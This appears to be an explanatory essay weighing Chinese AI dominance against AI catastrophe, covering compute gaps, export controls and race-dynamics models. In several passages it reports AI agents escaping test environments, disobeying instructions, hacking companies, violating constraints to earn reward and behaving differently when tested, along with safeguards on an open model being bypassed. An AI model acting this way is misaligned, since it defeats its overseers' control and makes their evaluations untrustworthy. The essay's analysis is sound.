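# Is China winning the AI race a greater danger than the risks of AI itself?

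## What are the two dangers, and who puts which first?

The United States and China lead the world in artificial intelligence, and since about 2023 American politicians, executives and researchers have argued over which of two dangers is greater. One is that China dominates the technology and uses it to spread authoritarian rule. The other is that AI itself causes a disaster, whoever builds it. The ranking matters because the remedies conflict. People more worried about Chinese dominance usually want American companies to move faster, while people more worried about the technology usually want everyone to slow down.

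The argument is mainly about frontier AI, meaning the most capable models that exist at a given time. The companies that build them, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, aim at artificial general intelligence (AGI): AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as skilled humans. Beyond AGI lies superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human at nearly everything. (The White House has used "Super Intelligence" since September 2026 for AI in general, which is a different thing.)

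An AI catastrophe means harm on the scale of civilisation, and it could result from misuse or loss of control. In misuse, a person or government takes a system that works as designed and uses it for something terrible, such as making a pathogen. In loss of control, the system acts against its operators' wishes and they cannot stop it. The cause that researchers worry about most is misalignment, where an AI system pursues goals its makers did not intend. This can happen because developers train a model on data and reward instead of writing its behaviour line by line. A small example from 2026 is OpenAI's admission, described by the host of the Council on Foreign Relations podcast *The Real AI Race Isn’t About Models. It’s About Compute*, that two of its models had escaped their testing environment. The incident was far from a catastrophe, but it was a similar kind of failure. The distinction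 between misuse and loss of control matters for China because a government can deter or arrest people who misuse AI and try to keep the technology from a rival, but neither approach helps against a system that its own builders have lost control of.

Race framing means describing US and Chinese AI development as a contest that one side wins and the other loses. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a guest on The Times' *China's Not the Problem. We Are*, finds it hard to call the situation a race because the two countries have very different goals for AI. Whether the framing fits matters because coming second would be far worse if AI can give the leader a decisive advantage, a lead large enough for one country to impose its will on the others, than if second place mostly means losing sales.

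### Andreessen's argument

The best-known case for putting China first is *Why AI Will Save the World* (Andreessen, 2023), by Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z). The firm published it in June 2023, about half a year after ChatGPT appeared, when AI researchers' extinction warnings were getting wide press coverage. Andreessen defines AI as a computer program that people own and control "like any other technology". He argues that human intelligence has produced nearly everything good in modern life, and that we have a moral obligation to develop AI because a technology that augments our intelligence should improve medicine, science, wages and even the conduct of war.

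He then explains why so many people are frightened of AI, using a theory about reform movements from economists' accounts of Prohibition. In this theory, "Baptists" sincerely believe a new technology needs restricting, while "Bootleggers" stand to profit from the restrictions and usually win. He puts some AI chief executives among the Bootleggers, because licensing rules would shield their companies from competition by start-ups and free software. He cites as a precedent the US banking reform of 2010, after which the banks that were "too big to fail" grew larger.

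He then considers five fears about AI. He calls the idea that AI will kill humanity "a profound category error". He argues that evolution shaped animals to fight for survival, but nothing similar has shaped AI, which is mathematics and code. In his view, it has no goals and will not come alive "any more than your toaster will". He also calls the fear unscientific, because its proponents offer no testable hypothesis and no way to tell when danger is near, and he compares them to an apocalyptic cult. He rejects three further fears, that AI will ruin society through harmful speech, destroy jobs or produce crippling inequality. He accepts the fifth, that AI will make it easier for bad people to do bad things, but he thinks this is manageable. He argues that existing laws already forbid the crimes in question, that defenders can use AI too, and that a ban would require a world government to watch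 every computer.

Andreessen discusses China last and calls it "the single greatest risk of AI". He says the Chinese Communist Party sees AI as a tool for controlling its population, and that it intends to export that model wherever it builds 5G networks, lends money under its Belt and Road infrastructure programme or supplies popular apps such as TikTok. His answer is the one he attributes to Ronald Reagan in the Cold War: "We win, they lose." He wants large companies and start-ups to build as fast as they can, with no government protection from competition for the large ones and no regulatory barriers for open-source AI. He also wants government and industry to work together on defences against misuse, and then to use their full combined power to make Western AI dominant everywhere, "including ultimately inside China itself".

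Andreessen puts China first by dismissing extinction and calling misuse manageable, without ever weighing extinction against Chinese dominance. His ranking is therefore only as good as the dismissal, which has a weak point. A system can pursue an objective in ways its makers would hate without being alive or wanting anything in the human sense, just as a chess program beats people without any desire to win. The critic Alan Jacobs, who annotated Andreessen's essay line by line, challenges the phrase "controlled by people" by pointing out that language models were already inventing court cases, which nobody had designed them to do. Jacobs himself sees no plausible way for AI to kill everyone, so even a reader who shares Andreessen's conclusion can find that he has not argued for it.

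Andreessen's complaint about testability was fairer in 2023 than it is now. By September 2026, *The real AI threat isn't China, it's accelerationism* (Hyams, 2026) could cite a run of reports about AI agents that disobeyed instructions, broke out of supposedly secure environments and hacked into companies. Hyams, a former chief executive of the jobs site Indeed, wrote as a board member of a political group that campaigns for AI guardrails, so the selection is partisan. Still, such incidents are the kind of evidence Andreessen asked for. They do not show that AI will kill anyone, but they do show that engineers have to work to keep it "controlled by people" and sometimes fail.

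Parts of Andreessen's plan are also in tension. He says nobody can ban AI because it is "like air" and will be everywhere. Yet he wants the West to dominate it while releasing open-source systems that Chinese engineers can download as easily as Americans can. He might reply that dominance depends on who leads, sells and deploys AI rather than on who has access to the code. That is reasonable, but it makes Chinese dominance sound more like a matter of market share and influence than of one side holding a weapon the other lacks.

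In July 2023 Marc Andreessen said on Joe Rogan's podcast that he has two different conversations with "the exact same person" in Washington (Mollman, 2023, *Marc Andreessen says his A.I. policy conversations in D.C. ‘go very differently’*). The official wants to damage American technology companies when they are the subject, but wants the same companies to succeed when China comes up. Andreessen argued that the conversation about China matters more than America's domestic debates because it concerns what kind of world people will live in fifty years from now, and he hoped more people would think beyond their own borders. A sceptic would hear an investor in AI companies explaining which argument gets regulators to back off. Both readings can be true. His financial interest is relevant by the standard he applies to Bootleggers, but it doesn't make him wrong about China.

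### Other routes to the same conclusion

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is an online movement that began in 2022 and wants technology to progress as fast as possible. *Tech Strikes Back*, in The New Atlantis, counts Andreessen among the movement's sympathisers, and DT Next's *The Automation Race* sums up its attitude as "all-gas, no-brakes". The movement's founding text, beff's *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, argues from physics rather than from rivalry with China. It claims that the universe favours arrangements of matter that capture more energy and replicate, that markets are good at finding such arrangements, and that central control is bad at it because no planner can model so complex a system. It mentions China's Communist Party only as an example of how even complete surveillance would fail to steer society well.

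"Beff" is Guillaume Verdon, a former Google quantum-computing engineer who founded a chip company. He raises the rivalry between nations in a December 2023 interview, the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Guillaume Verdon*, saying that ideologies of slowing down serve "our adversaries more than it serves us". He compares them to the German green movement, which by his account closed nuclear plants and left the country dependent on Russian energy. He does not name China in that passage, but others have since made the point about China explicitly, including Leavy (2026) in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*.

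Verdon expects markets to take care of safety. If the firms that deploy AI are liable for what it does, customers will buy reliable systems and unreliable ones will disappear. This reasoning is sensible for ordinary product failures, where a company sells a bad product, loses money and improves, but poor for a failure so large that nobody gets a second try. He also declines to estimate the probability that AI kills most people, because he thinks the future is too chaotic. But the probability could still be high, and if chaos makes the pessimists' forecasts unreliable, it also undermines his own confidence in growth.

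Verdon's politics separate him from most people who worry about China. He wants "separation of AI and state", and he rejects the idea that geopolitical competition justifies keeping AI behind closed doors. He thinks America's advantage over its rivals is variety and free markets, which a government-backed AI cartel would throw away. According to Reason's *Guillaume Verdon* (2024), he wants AGI to arrive soon and stay beyond the control of any one company or government. Not all accelerationists oppose restraint. *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing* (Rao, 2026) defends pacing, which means deliberately limiting how fast capabilities advance without halting development, on the theory that "slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI".

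Leopold Aschenbrenner wants nearly the opposite of what Verdon wants. A former researcher on OpenAI's alignment team, he published the essay *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. He judged AGI plausible by about 2027, based on trends in algorithmic efficiency and compute (the chips and computing capacity used to train and run models). He expected automated AI researchers to then make years of progress in perhaps one, leading to superintelligence that would give whoever had it a decisive military advantage. He thought American labs guarded their secrets so badly that China could steal it. He concluded that a start-up could not be trusted with superintelligence, so the US government would and should take over, in a project modeled on the Manhattan Project.

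Aschenbrenner, unlike Andreessen, takes misalignment seriously. He thinks controlling systems much smarter than their makers is an unsolved technical problem that can be solved but is easy to get wrong in a hurry. He therefore argues that a comfortable American lead is itself a safety measure, because the leader can use some of that lead to check its systems, while two closely matched rivals cannot. This argument assumes that the leader would actually slow down to do so, which is uncertain.

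In a *Washington Post* article of July 2024, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, presented the future of AI as a choice between political systems. Either the United States and its allies would spread AI and its benefits widely, or authoritarian governments would use it to entrench and extend their power. He asked for better security at the labs, heavy investment in data centres and electricity, clear rules on exports, and international norms with an emphasis on safety. He was not dismissing the risk of extinction from AI, which a public statement he signed in 2023 ranked with pandemics and nuclear war. By September 2026 he was backing slower development of frontier AI. Huxiu's *美国AI减速论暗战背后，又为中国设下“鸿门宴* (2026), a hostile Chinese commentary, attributed this change to how much OpenAI was spending on computing.

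The defence industry has its own version of the argument, which does not depend on a forecast about AGI. Alex Karp co-founded Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to Western armed forces and intelligence services. In a *New York Times* essay of July 2023, he compared the moment to the one atomic scientists faced in 1945 and argued that the West should not hold back from building AI weapons, because its adversaries would build them regardless. Karp conceded that the technology was dangerous, and he wanted technical limits to stop AI programs from connecting themselves to power grids and defence networks. His claim is the narrowest in this group and perhaps the easiest to defend, since armies can use AI that is well short of superhuman. It also leaves the most room for agreement with the other side, because a country can build military software quickly and still go slowly with superintelligence.

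### The opposing claim, and the view that both dangers are grave

People who put the technology first answer that an AI nobody controls harms everyone, including whoever builds it, so building a superintelligence before China would not protect Americans if they lost control of it. Katja Grace, who researches the future of AI, made the point before Andreessen wrote. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace (2022) observes that people who fear a machine that could seize the world often propose to build a better-behaved one sooner. She suggests considering the simpler alternative of not building such machines, at least while nobody knows how they would behave. Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, goes further. On a podcast of the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy think tank, he argued that superintelligence could destroy all humans within the lifetimes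 of people now alive, and that the United States, China and other countries should stop it together. The physicist Max Tegmark calls the contest to build it first a "suicide race". The difficulty for all of them is that if one country abstains and the other does not, the machine still gets built.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, considers both dangers grave. His October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* proposed an "entente", in which a coalition of democracies would secure its supply of chips, scale up AI quickly, and deny its adversaries the means to keep up, chiefly through export controls (US and allied limits on selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China). The coalition would use its military superiority to put pressure on adversaries, while offering a share in AI's benefits to more and more countries, until even its opponents found it better to join than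 to compete. Amodei, too, had signed the 2023 extinction statement, and his company's founders left OpenAI largely over safety. He wants a lead over China partly because it would leave room for caution.

The worry is that a coalition trying to win "quickly" would give up the caution that winning was meant to allow, and that China would respond to the pressure by racing harder. Amodei has since moved towards restraint at home while keeping up the pressure on China. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) describes his September 2026 plan as combining slower frontier AI development with a refusal to sell China powerful chips.

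### The dispute as a comparison of expected losses

Much of this disagreement is easier to see in a simple formula. Let p be the chance of an AI catastrophe, from anybody's AI, and set the loss from a catastrophe at 1. Let q be the chance that China comes to dominate if there is no catastrophe. Let L be how bad that dominance would be relative to catastrophe, so that L = 0.5 means half as bad. Then

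Expected loss = p + (1 − p) × q × L

The factor (1 − p) is there because China can dominate only if the world avoids catastrophe. By this measure, a policy is better if its expected loss is lower.

The following numbers are invented to illustrate the comparison. Suppose that if the United States races, the chance of catastrophe (p) is 0.10 and the chance of Chinese dominance if there is no catastrophe (q) is 0.2. Suppose that if the United States alone slows down, p falls to 0.05 but q rises to 0.5. Let L be how bad Chinese dominance would be as a fraction of how bad catastrophe would be. The expected loss is then 0.10 + 0.18L from racing and 0.05 + 0.475L from slowing down. Racing is better when L exceeds about 0.17, so on these numbers, someone who thinks Chinese dominance is at least a fifth as bad as catastrophe should favor racing.

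The table adds a more dangerous race, and a mutual slowdown that China also keeps to and that therefore leaves q at 0.2.

| Racing | Alternative | Racing is better if L exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| p = 0.10, q = 0.2 | Unilateral slowdown: p = 0.05, q = 0.5 | about 0.17 |
| p = 0.20, q = 0.2 | Unilateral slowdown: p = 0.05, q = 0.5 | about 0.48 |
| p = 0.10, q = 0.2 | Mutual slowdown: p = 0.05, q = 0.2 | 5 |

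Compared with a mutual slowdown, racing makes sense only if Chinese dominance would be five times as bad as catastrophe. This threshold does not depend on how dangerous the race is. It is 1/q whenever the chance of Chinese dominance (q) is the same under both policies and the chance of catastrophe (p) is higher under racing. Racing then only makes catastrophe more likely, which could count as an improvement only for someone who would prefer catastrophe to a one-in-five chance of living under Chinese dominance. Some people do think a permanent global tyranny would be worse than extinction, but few think it would be five times worse.

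Most of the people above disagree about p and q, and less about L than their rhetoric suggests. Andreessen in effect sets the extinction part of p at zero and expects AI defences to handle misuse, so for him slowing down adds no safety and any positive L justifies racing. Aschenbrenner thinks a large American lead lowers both p and q. If he is right, there is no trade-off. Soares puts p so high for any superintelligence that q hardly matters, because no one would survive to be dominated.

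The case for a unilateral slowdown is weakest if Chinese labs press on towards the same systems. Because p includes catastrophes from Chinese AI, an American slowdown may then barely reduce it. If p stays at 0.10 while q rises to 0.5, racing is the better choice at any L above zero. A large American lead strengthens the case for slowing down. If the United States is far enough ahead that slowing down raises q only to 0.3, the threshold in the first row climbs from 0.17 to 0.48, the same increase as when the race becomes twice as dangerous.

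L is as much a judgement of value as of fact, and it covers outcomes as different as a world that runs on Chinese software and a world under a surveillance state that nobody can ever overthrow. Andreessen uses "dominance" for both the export of surveillance and a contest for markets, which call for different values of L. The formula also leaves out the benefits of AI when it goes well, which make up most of his case. Every year of delay postpones new medicines and higher incomes, and a fuller comparison would count that against both kinds of slowdown.

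The threshold of 5 also assumes that the mutual slowdown holds. If China cheats undetected, q rises to 0.5, as if the United States had slowed down alone. With a one-in-ten chance of such cheating, the threshold falls to about 1.3. At even odds it falls to about 0.33, and racing looks attractive again to anyone who thinks Chinese dominance would be at least a third as bad as catastrophe.

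## How close is China to leading in AI, and what would a lead give it?

Comparing the expected losses requires a rough idea of how likely China is to dominate AI and how bad that would be. By most public measures in late 2026, the best Chinese models are three to seven months behind the best American ones. China is much further behind in the computing power needed to build them.

### The gap in models

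The most recent estimate of the lag is three months. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) examines the leading open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify. For each one, it finds the date when a publicly available closed model first matched its score on an index of AI capability. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score 93 days earlier. The estimate depends a good deal on when it is made, because the lag was only 64 days when Moonshot released the weights on 4 November, and it grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open model.

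Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, used its own index to estimate that open-weight models lagged by an average of four months between January and May 2026. The difference in ability is about the same as that between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

The gap is wider in cybersecurity. Epoch found in October 2026 that the best open-weight model for this work, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored about as well as closed models had six to seven months earlier (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested slightly older Chinese models in summer 2026 and put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025 (*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*).

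These figures probably understate the American lead, because they leave out models that the public cannot use. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic gave only selected partners access to Claude Mythos Preview, because the model could build sophisticated cyberattacks by itself. *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), written by Anthropic employees, reports that GLM-5.3 had strong abilities of the same kind by September, five months after Anthropic announced Mythos and longer after it first had the model running. Chinese companies have unreleased models too, but less computing power to devote to them.

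Public tests can also understate how far a follower lags, because developers can tune a model to questions they have seen. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong that analyzed 17 benchmarks, found that open models were four to six months behind on public tests and eight to ten months behind on tests with secret questions.

Many Americans first took the Chinese laboratories seriously in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that worked through problems step by step before answering. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that R1 rivalled OpenAI's o1 at about a thirtieth of the cost. Investors wondered whether AI would need so many expensive chips, and Nvidia, which designs most of them, lost nearly $600 billion in market value in a day. By Raschka's measure, R1 was 130 days behind when it launched, about twice the lag of Kimi K3.1 Pro at its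 launch. R1 was a shock because of its price and because people had paid little attention to Chinese AI before.

### Why compute is the main constraint

AI developers need compute to train models, run them for users, and do the experiments that reveal better training methods, so a lab with few chips discovers fewer ways to get by with less compute. As AI models take over more of the research, labs can increasingly use extra compute to run more AI researchers.

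Anthropic's *2028*, a policy paper from May 2026, makes the fullest case that China is short of compute. Anthropic competes with Chinese laboratories and uses the paper to call for measures that would hold them back, so its figures need checking. The paper cites an analysis in which Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, produces 4% as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. It also cites an estimate that the United States would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector if it tightened its restrictions.

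The 4% agrees with a separate calculation in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026), a summary of research at Epoch AI. Somala and Bye estimate that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 against Nvidia's 6 million, and that Huawei's flagship chip has about a seventh of the computing power of Nvidia's B300. A quarter of the chips at a seventh of the power comes to about 4%. They expect Huawei to remain around four years behind until 2030, because export controls prevent its manufacturer from getting the machines that make the densest chips.

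Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. China's share understates the computing power Chinese companies use, because it excludes chips they rent in other countries.

Satellite photographs show the same imbalance. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) counted the cooling units on Huawei's buildings in Inner Mongolia to work out how much power the computers inside could draw. They estimate that the site, probably one of China's largest, has the computing power of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, though it could be from 36,000 to 141,000. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee has about 14 times as much.

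China has plenty of electricity, which could help it narrow the gap, according to *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* (Yew and Wen, 2026). Abundant power lets a company run inefficient chips in larger numbers, but it helps less when the company cannot get the chips.

China has a seventh of the compute but is only months behind, partly because a follower already knows what works and can skip the failed experiments. Distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers, also helps. Anthropic accuses Chinese laboratories of opening thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect answers from American models. If distillation accounts for much of their progress, they can follow closely but would have trouble overtaking, because they would have no stronger model to copy. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, suggests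 that the lag could grow to nine months as export controls have more effect and American companies crack down on distillation.

### The dispute over export controls

The best-known critic of the controls is Jensen Huang, who co-founded Nvidia and ran it until November 2026. He argues that they make American firms lose the Chinese market and speed up Chinese chipmaking, because customers who cannot buy from Nvidia buy from its Chinese rivals. In April 2026 he called conceding that market "a disservice to our country", as Technopolis News reported in *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). Huang had an obvious financial interest. The Associated Press reported in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) that he resigned after scrutiny of his ties to a Chinese executive who once led Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected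 of diverting Nvidia chips to China.

Some of what he warned about has happened. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported that homemade chips were taking over the Chinese market by August 2026, but they have not caught up in quality or quantity. The controls explain only part of Chinese chipmakers' growth, because Beijing had been subsidising them for years before the controls began in 2022.

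Chinese laboratories say chips are their bottleneck. Anthropic quotes an executive at a large Chinese cloud company who called the effect of supplying the restricted chips "huge, really huge" and dismissed the idea that imports would slow China's drive for self-sufficiency. People who want to buy chips have a reason to say this, but Moonshot's difficulties are harder to discount. Krywko (2026) reports in *China's Kimi K3 and the rise of open-weight AI models* that the company stopped taking new subscribers three days after unveiling its Kimi K3 model in July 2026 because it had run out of computing capacity.

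Huang and his critics can both be right about the facts. Export controls may give Huawei more customers and still leave Chinese laboratories with far less compute than they would otherwise have. If so, they disagree largely about timing. Someone who expects AI to transform the world by 2028, as Anthropic does, cares most about how many good chips China has before then. Over twenty years, a Chinese chip industry that no longer needs the West would matter more.

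The export rules changed twice in 2026. In January, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for sales of Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China. The United States still bans sales of its most advanced chips to China. Covington's *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) explains that H200s must first pass through independent testing in the United States, and the government collects a 25% tariff when the chips enter the country on their way to China.

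Washington approved ten Chinese buyers for Nvidia's H200 chips, but Beijing then restricted imports. In November about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong without permission to enter the mainland, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion worth of the licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. It has since stopped shipping them, and its interim chief executive did not say why.

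The other change restricts the renting of chips abroad. American law had restricted the sale of chips but not their remote use, so Chinese companies trained models on Nvidia hardware rented in South-East Asian data centres. In mid-November the bureau issued a rule against this (*BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*, 2026). The Associated Press reports that data centres abroad that serve Chinese companies must now identify their users, and that chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil face extra licensing. It is too early to judge the rule, but if it works, Chinese laboratories will lose one of their main ways around the controls.

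### The dispute over open-weight models

Unlike chips, which can be stopped at a border, an open-weight model can't be recalled once thousands of people have downloaded it. Andreessen Horowitz nevertheless argues that the United States must lead in open-weight models. Developers worldwide build on the best free model, the firm reasons, so if that model is Chinese, the tools and standards built around it will favour China. The firm invests in start-ups, which benefit from free models, but the concern is real. The best American open-weight model in December 2026, Amazon's Ergo, was about three months behind Kimi K3.1 Pro on Raschka's measure.

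The shortage of chips may be one reason Chinese companies give their models away. Krywko points out that Moonshot can spread Kimi far beyond its own data centres if other organisations run it on their machines. American chip controls may therefore encourage the releases that worry American officials.

Critics of open weights worry that rivals get the capability for free and that users can strip out any safeguards the model had. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, refused none of the hacking or dangerous-biology tasks that the non-profit SaferAI set it. Fasano and colleagues found that simple tricks usually got past GLM-5.3's safeguards, though they also say that defenders can use the model to secure their systems. Their employer sells a competing product, but Epoch AI has shown independently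 that GLM-5.3 can build attacks from security fixes. The model worked backwards from fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet delivered to users, and built attacks on six versions of the browser for about $1,000 each.

An American ban on open weights would leave Chinese models on the internet. Washington debated a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), which favours open models. For now, American companies could release something slightly better than Kimi without giving Chinese laboratories much, because their best closed models are further ahead than that. If they released those best models, Chinese developers would get at once what now takes them months to match. The United States therefore can't lead in open models without giving up some of its advantage over China.

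### What a lead would give Beijing

Critics of China mention the harm of automated repression first. Authoritarian rulers have always needed large numbers of people to watch and punish everyone else, and those people can refuse. Anthropic argues that powerful AI may remove this limit. It points to Xinjiang, where security agencies have combined facial recognition, biometric records and communications monitoring to control ethnic minorities. It also says Chinese exports of surveillance technology have helped other autocrats stifle dissent.

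These are grave harms, but China does not need the world's best AI to cause them. The cameras in Xinjiang worked with systems far weaker than today's, and a police force can read private messages with a model that is six months old. Foreign governments that buy surveillance equipment care about price at least as much as quality. An American lead would do little to protect people in China from their own government, unless it kept the Communist Party from getting very powerful AI for years.

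Being first matters more in cyber operations, where even a few months' lead is valuable to either side. If a government is the first to find a flaw in software, it can use the flaw to break into foreign networks until defenders discover and repair it. Defenders had a head start with Mythos Preview and, by Fasano and colleagues' count, used the model to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese laboratory had built such a model first, the Communist Party could have used it to get further into American infrastructure.

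Other military uses fall somewhere in between. Anthropic says China's armed forces already use DeepSeek models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles, and it expects that a government could deploy a new capability within weeks. That is plausible for software, but drones and ships take much longer to build, and building them depends more on a country's factories than on how its models rank on benchmarks.

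### Would any lead be decisive?

An edge in hacking or drones is much smaller than the decisive advantage that Aschenbrenner expects from superintelligence. The political scientist James Fearon doubts that AI would give any country such an advantage, because of nuclear deterrence. A country that could still destroy its enemy's cities after an attack does not have to obey orders. To escape that threat, the country leading in AI would have to find nearly all the other side's submarines and mobile launchers, cripple its command systems, or shoot down almost every missile. It would also have to be sure of success without a rehearsal. Superintelligence might eventually make some of this possible, but factories would still have to build the sensors and interceptors, and the rival would see at least some of them and build more weapons in response.

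Copying also shrinks a lead. If Chinese laboratories can match a public American model within months, American laboratories could presumably do the same to a Chinese one, and they have more chips to do it with. Spies could shorten the delay further by stealing a model's weights. But distillation works only on a model that outsiders can query, and a government with a decisive system would be unlikely to sell access to it. A thief short of chips also couldn't run as many copies of a stolen model as its owner.

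The strongest reason to think a small lead might become decisive is Aschenbrenner's forecast that AI research will be automated. If automation packed ten years' work into one, a country three months behind would be behind by two and a half years' work at the old pace, and the gap might keep growing. But automated research favours whoever has the most compute, and China has less than the United States. Anthropic hopes, partly for the sake of safety, that tighter controls could give the United States a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. To gain a decisive advantage, China would have to overtake the United States with a fraction of the chips, keep its methods secret and find a way to counter American nuclear weapons. That is possible, especially if the United States stopped AI development for several years, but much less likely than China staying a close second.

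### Is China racing to superintelligence?

China's companies and its government seem to want somewhat different things. Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek are trying to match the best American models, and DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has named AGI as the company's goal. The government has put tens of billions of dollars into AI and semiconductors, but its AI+ initiative mainly aims to get AI into ordinary use across the economy and the state, and also prioritizes robots. This fits Kyle Chan's view that China and the United States have different goals.

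Beijing's decision to keep out the 600,000 H200 chips waiting in Hong Kong suggests that it expects a long contest, in which independence from American suppliers is worth a slower start. An H200 does about as much raw computation as an H100, so these chips have roughly seven times the computing power of Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia. They also come to more than half of everything Huawei will make in 2026, on Somala and Bye's estimates. A government that believed superintelligence was close, and that the first to build it would rule the world, would surely have let them in. Beijing may be giving up less than it seems, though, since James reports that Chinese buyers have to keep most of their licensed H200s outside the mainland anyway, where they may still be able to use them.

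China's priorities could change quickly if its leaders saw AI transforming American research or weapons, and its laboratories are good enough to support such a shift. At present, though, Chinese dominance is more likely to be commercial, with cheap Chinese models and data centres becoming the standard in much of the world. Anthropic's pessimistic scenario for 2028 describes this outcome, with Chinese AI spreading because it is inexpensive and good enough. That would give Beijing real influence over the countries that came to depend on it. The United States could compete for those markets with lower prices and better open models, but reaching superintelligence a few months sooner would not obviously help.

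## Does racing China make an AI catastrophe more likely?

Trying to stay ahead of China could itself make an AI catastrophe more likely. Companies and governments in a hurry may skip precautions, and a rival that fears losing may do something desperate.

### Tegmark's "suicide race"

In *The Hopium Wars* (2024), an essay against Amodei's proposed entente of democracies, Max Tegmark argues that the race to AGI is a suicide race because developers are closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it. Everyone loses a suicide race as soon as anyone finishes, whereas the winner of an arms race ends up better off than the loser. He adds that if the West scales up quickly, China will almost certainly do the same, and both will cut corners on safety. When a commission advised Congress that November to fund a "Manhattan Project" for AGI, Tegmark replied in *Max Tegmark on AGI Manhattan Project*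 (2024) that a race would leave no opportunity to solve the control problem.

The answer depends almost entirely on whether developers can control AGI. If AGI is uncontrolled by default, a country that built it without a rival would lose control too, and competition with China only makes the disaster happen sooner. If developers learn to control AGI in time, the contest becomes an ordinary arms race, and winning it has some value.

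Tegmark argues that companies have mostly trained models not to say harmful things, which is different from giving them harmless goals. He challenges anyone who disagrees to publish a plan for controlling AGI, and he doesn't believe that companies are keeping good plans secret. He reasons that a company with a working method would want its competitors to use it, because it would rather lose to a rival that controls its AGI than to the machines.

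Tegmark's alternative is "tool AI", AI that people can control and that helps them with specific goals. Countries would develop it at full speed under safety standards like those for drugs and aircraft, and would hold back AGI until its makers could quantify the risk of losing control. This would keep many of the benefits Andreessen wants. But since Tegmark defines tool AI as controllable, regulators would still have to work out which systems qualify, which is hard for the same reasons that controlling AI is hard.

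Events in 2026 support a weak form of his premise. In August, OpenAI and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, each published a report on a hacking incident that involved OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites the incident as evidence that AI systems knowingly violate their constraints to earn reward, the score that training teaches them to seek. The paper also notes that frontier models can often tell when someone is testing them and sometimes change their behaviour, which makes the tests less informative.

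The incident shows that OpenAI, one of the world's leading AI companies, could not reliably make its agents follow rules. It is far from proof that nobody will ever control AGI, and people could still investigate afterwards. It is also poor evidence about racing, because OpenAI's agents might have done the same if China had no AI industry.

### Why sensible teams would cut corners

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a simple mathematical model to find when rational developers would sacrifice safety for speed. In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a skill level drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, which is skill minus safety, wins. Its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise works.

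A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds, 1 − e if a rival's AI succeeds, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. This makes e the equivalent of L in the expected-loss comparison.

Suppose first that nobody knows how skilled any team is. If a team reduces its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of letting a rival win is worth s × e. The cost is an extra risk ε of disaster in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which is one time in n. The gain and the cost balance when

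s = μ / (e × n)

or at s = 1 if the formula gives more than 1. No team can then do better by changing its own safety level, a situation that game theorists call a Nash equilibrium.

Enmity between teams raises the danger because it makes winning more valuable. Adding teams also raises it, because each team is less likely to win. Its own recklessness is then less likely to cause the disaster, so it has less reason to be careful.

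Knowing about rivals' progress usually makes a catastrophe more likely. Suppose everyone knows everyone's skill, and the best team is ahead by Δ and has a safety level of s. The second team could overtake by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ, for a payoff of about s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it expects s × (1 − e), where e is the fraction of the payoff it loses when a rival wins. The leader can therefore discourage the second team by setting s = Δ/e, but any more safety would give the second team a reason to overtake, so a team with a narrow lead has to take large risks to keep it.

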